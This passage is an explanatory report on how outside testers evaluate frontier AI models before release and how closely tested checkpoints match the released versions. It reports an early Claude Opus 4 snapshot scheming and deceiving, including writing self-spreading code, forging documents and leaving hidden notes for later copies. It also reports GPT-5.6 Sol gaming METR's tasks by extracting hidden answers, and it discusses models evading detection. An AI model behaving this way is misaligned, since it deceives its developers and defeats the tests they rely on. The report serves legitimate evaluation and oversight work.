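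METR has used a margin based on its main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. In November 2025 METR put this at 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It then projected the growth in time horizons forward from earlier models, allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model in-house 60 days sooner, and took a figure near the top of the range. This gave at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR rounded up to 20 hours. It thought that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for a model to survive and spread on its own, or to speed up AI research tenfold.

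The forecast seems to have held at least until March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR put that model's time horizon at about 6 hours, or roughly 13 if successes from cheating are counted. METR has revised its set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

### Testing final candidates

A margin is a guess about the released model, and testing that model directly would be better. OpenAI came closer to this with GPT-4o in 2024 than it had with GPT-4. It divided the outside red teaming of GPT-4o into four phases. Ten people worked on early checkpoints, then 30 on checkpoints with early safeguards, then 65 on later checkpoints and candidates for release. In the last phase, 65 testers used final candidates through the voice mode of ChatGPT's iPhone app, as a customer would. They were testing late training,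 late safeguards and the surrounding product together.

This final phase focused on voice. OpenAI released GPT-4o's text features on 13 May, but the red teaming ran until late June, so some of it took place after that release. OpenAI also refers to "candidates", in the plural, and doesn't say whether it changed the chosen one afterwards.

OpenAI published results from the same tests for an early version and a deployed version of GPT-4o. It had not published such a comparison for GPT-4's responses to harmful requests.

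| Test of GPT-4o's voice features | Early version | Deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice when it should refuse | 83% | 98% |
| Complies when it should, for example by naming the source of a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Responds correctly to questions about a speaker's personal traits | 60% | 84% |

The second row makes the first more convincing, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would have done worse on it. OpenAI calculated these figures itself, and they cover a few narrow behaviours, but they give a rough idea of how much a tester's early results might have differed from results on the released product.

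OpenAI did less with outsiders for GPT-4.5. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days. OpenAI also showed METR some of its internal results, which seemed to agree with METR's own quick tests. OpenAI reused attacks that red teamers had devised against other models instead of hiring people to attack the new model directly. On a set devised against o3-mini, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers 51% of the time and o3-mini only 26%. OpenAI says o3-mini's low score is unsurprising because its testers had developed the attacks against that model alone. GPT-4.5's score is less impressive for the same reason, since nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

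### The dispute of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this reckless.

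The Financial Times also reported that a former technical employee called it bad practice for OpenAI to run safety tests on checkpoints that it then developed further, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

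Comparing months of testing with days is partly misleading, because most of the experts who tested GPT-4 put in a total of one working week or less over those months. A full-time team with ready-made tasks could do as much in days. But spreading the work out has its own value. Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, said a person who knew about the tests, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

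Another complaint concerned fine-tuning, which ARC had not had access to in 2023. OpenAI had promised to test whether specially trained versions of its models could help with biological weapons, but the Financial Times reported that it had done this only for older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no standard required such tests, and that it followed best practice and published what it did.

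Five days after Chivers's summary appeared, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. In its system card, OpenAI (2025) states that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR worked for 15 days, longer than the press reports had suggested, but it evaluated earlier checkpoints. Its estimate of an hour and a half for o3's time horizon therefore applies to a version earlier than the one released. OpenAI gives only one estimate for each model, so readers can't check its claim that the versions were nearly identical. It could have settled this by running a sample of METR's tasks on both versions.

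The American and British government institutes that tested the models also had early access, and the British one tested an early version of the safeguards. In a separate exercise, red teamers looked for weaknesses in how the models handled pictures. They used several near-final checkpoints, which OpenAI grouped together in the results.

### Claude Opus 4's early snapshot

A case from the following month shows how much a checkpoint can differ from the release. Anthropic had asked Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo looked mainly for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developers don't share. It found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some artificial scenarios, the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents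 and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, but it still advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic attributed most of this to a known fault. The snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, and most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It didn't think the omission was the whole cause, and it made several changes to training.

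Before launch, Anthropic repeated its own tests on the final model but had no results from Apollo's tests on it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the system prompt made Claude part of an app designed to deceive its users, for example by selling them sham medical products. Early snapshots went along with this in almost every case, while the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Anthropic also ran an automated audit of the final model's behaviour. It concluded from scenarios similar to Apollo's, in that audit and elsewhere, that the model would now behave "roughly in line with other deployed models" in such situations.

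Apollo Research later tested the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published a comparison with the snapshot in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. The comparison used seven tasks in two settings. When the prompt gave the model a goal without stressing its importance, or in one task gave no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the snapshot. When the prompt stressed that only the goal mattered, there was no significant difference overall, as the released version schemed less on four tasks and more on three.

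Anthropic was only partly right. Its further training did change how the model behaved without much encouragement, but even the lower rate was above that of every Claude Sonnet model in Apollo's comparison. A retest before the launch would have shown this.

The pattern looks like the one in GPT-4, where safety training changed the model's willingness to do things more than its ability to do them. Apollo warns against applying this distinction too neatly to its own results, because its tests measure a mixture of willingness and ability.

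Apollo also came to doubt its advice. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or what safeguards the released model would have, and it was unsure whether it had been too cautious. It would have preferred to recommend an investigation and more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic did do more safety training, but it says it had already noticed much the same problems, so it might have done the training without Apollo's advice.

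### Final checkpoints and short deadlines

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how late testers may learn which version they have.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 7 November | METR receives another checkpoint |
| 11 November | METR learns that the checkpoint of 7 November counts as the final one |
| 12 November | METR learns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint, and that it should ideally repeat its tests |
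| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR collected its main results after the warning about the bug. It had the right checkpoint for five days before it could collect data it fully trusted, which left two days until the preliminary report. METR still got some use from the early checkpoint by reading many of its failed attempts to find out whether the tasks were faulty. Removing seven suspect tasks raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

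Some testers had even less time. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published access times and then spot-checked them. According to this list, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch in February 2026. Apollo received its first checkpoint of the same model twelve days before the launch and a second checkpoint two days after the first. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long. Declining was probably more useful than giving a hurried verdict, since a quick "nothing found" could have falsely reassured readers.

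In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that was about as close to the released model as an outside tester could expect. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and access to the model's unedited reasoning. It also sent a guide to setting up Codex, its own scaffolding for coding. This access dealt with most of the differences that had weakened ARC's test in 2023.

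The evaluation still did not produce a firm estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because the result depended on how METR scored the model's cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treated attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
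|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, so a tester can now have the right version of a model and still not know how capable it is. METR relied partly on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that this model could not fully automate AI research.

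The finished model may also be the wrong one to test for some risks. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 both include a caution that tests of a fully trained model support only limited assurances, and that testing during development may be important too. Developers can use a model internally, or have it stolen, well before they release it.

### Written assurances from the developer

A developer knows far more than an outsider about how it trained a model. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR therefore gave OpenAI a list of questions, which METR calls an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

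METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results
- it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

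The last of these addresses a weakness of ARC's 2023 test, in which Barnes's team had to guess which faults extra training would remove. If OpenAI had known of a simple way to make the model much better, it would have had to tell METR or give a false answer. METR's published summary contains no promise that OpenAI would release the checkpoint METR tested. METR learned that separately, during the evaluation.

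METR had not independently verified the statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. A false or careless answer could therefore undermine the conclusion without METR noticing. Written answers are still better than none, because they commit the company to specific claims that later evidence could contradict.

The terms of METR's work limit how much the public can rely on it. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the reports. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

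Assurances also work poorly for questions the developer can't answer. METR was somewhat reassured by how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers couldn't determine which from a normal pre-release test, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

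By late 2026 METR was asking for such access. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it proposes to study incidents inside AI companies, whether the companies' internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the companies' research. METR still tests individual models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but the most important version for the risks in its proposal may never be released to the public.

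### Saying which version was tested

The easiest remedy is to state which version produced each result. This helps readers see where a gap may exist, though it doesn't narrow it. In its card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic says that the results come from the final, deployed model unless it specifies otherwise, and it labels Apollo's findings as those of an early snapshot. The card also reports that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests without Anthropic's stricter safeguards and 98.76% with them. The safeguards blocked every harmful response on biology.

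OpenAI notes in its o3 system card that the figures for older models come from those models' latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures at launch. The GPT-4 card needed many such notes.

Outside testers have also become more exact about which version of a model they tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) lists three released models and one pre-release snapshot of a Claude model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its evaluations up to July 2026, often includes a short description of the version tested.

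| Model | Tester | Version | What a reader still can't tell from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo | An early snapshot | How much training was still to come |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Apollo | A near-final checkpoint | What OpenAI changed afterwards |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo | A "representative final checkpoint" | Whether it was the released model or only similar to it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Which tools, filters and instructions customers would have |

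"Near-final" is a fairly vague description. It could mean a version from the day before release or one that still lacked a round of safety training. A date and a sentence about what changed afterward would be more useful.

OpenAI went further in its playbook of May 2026. It recommends that evaluators report the model, its reasoning setting, tools, scaffolding and safeguards, and how much time and money they allowed for each attempt. It also recommends that they explain how closely the tested set-up matches the claim they are making. OpenAI gives good reasons for reporting more than the model's name. In one set of cybersecurity tests, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. Following these recommendations would have prevented much of the confusion over GPT-4's system card. But OpenAI doesn't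 explicitly ask for the date of the checkpoint or a list of what the developer changed after the test.

### Rules on retesting

Voluntary practices can lapse when a release is urgent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers versions and testing time in more detail, though companies can choose whether to sign it. According to miclchen, an appendix on testing describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most serious risks and methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators, gives a similar figure for substantially new systems.

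Of the cases on miclchen's list, GPT-5 comes closest to 20 business days. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August, though METR's active work took three weeks. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had only eight days with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the code, since its own staff may have tested the model for longer. Even 20 days wouldn't help much if testers spent them on a version that the company then replaced.

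The code covers later changes by requiring signatories to update the report on each model that they send to the EU's AI Office. They must do so when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes to a model's abilities through further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. These triggers match the main ways GPT-4 changed after its tests, and they continue to apply after release. For their most capable models, signatories must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

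California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The biggest of these companies must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an outsider to test the released version, or anyone to repeat a particular test.

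The law also leaves each large developer to explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Anthropic took a fairly broad view even before the law. When it updated Claude Opus 4 to version 4.1 in August 2025, it published a *System Card Addendum* (2025) with sections on harmful requests, bias, attacks through web pages, alignment and the Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with a narrower view could treat a change like GPT-4's June 2023 update as too small to report.
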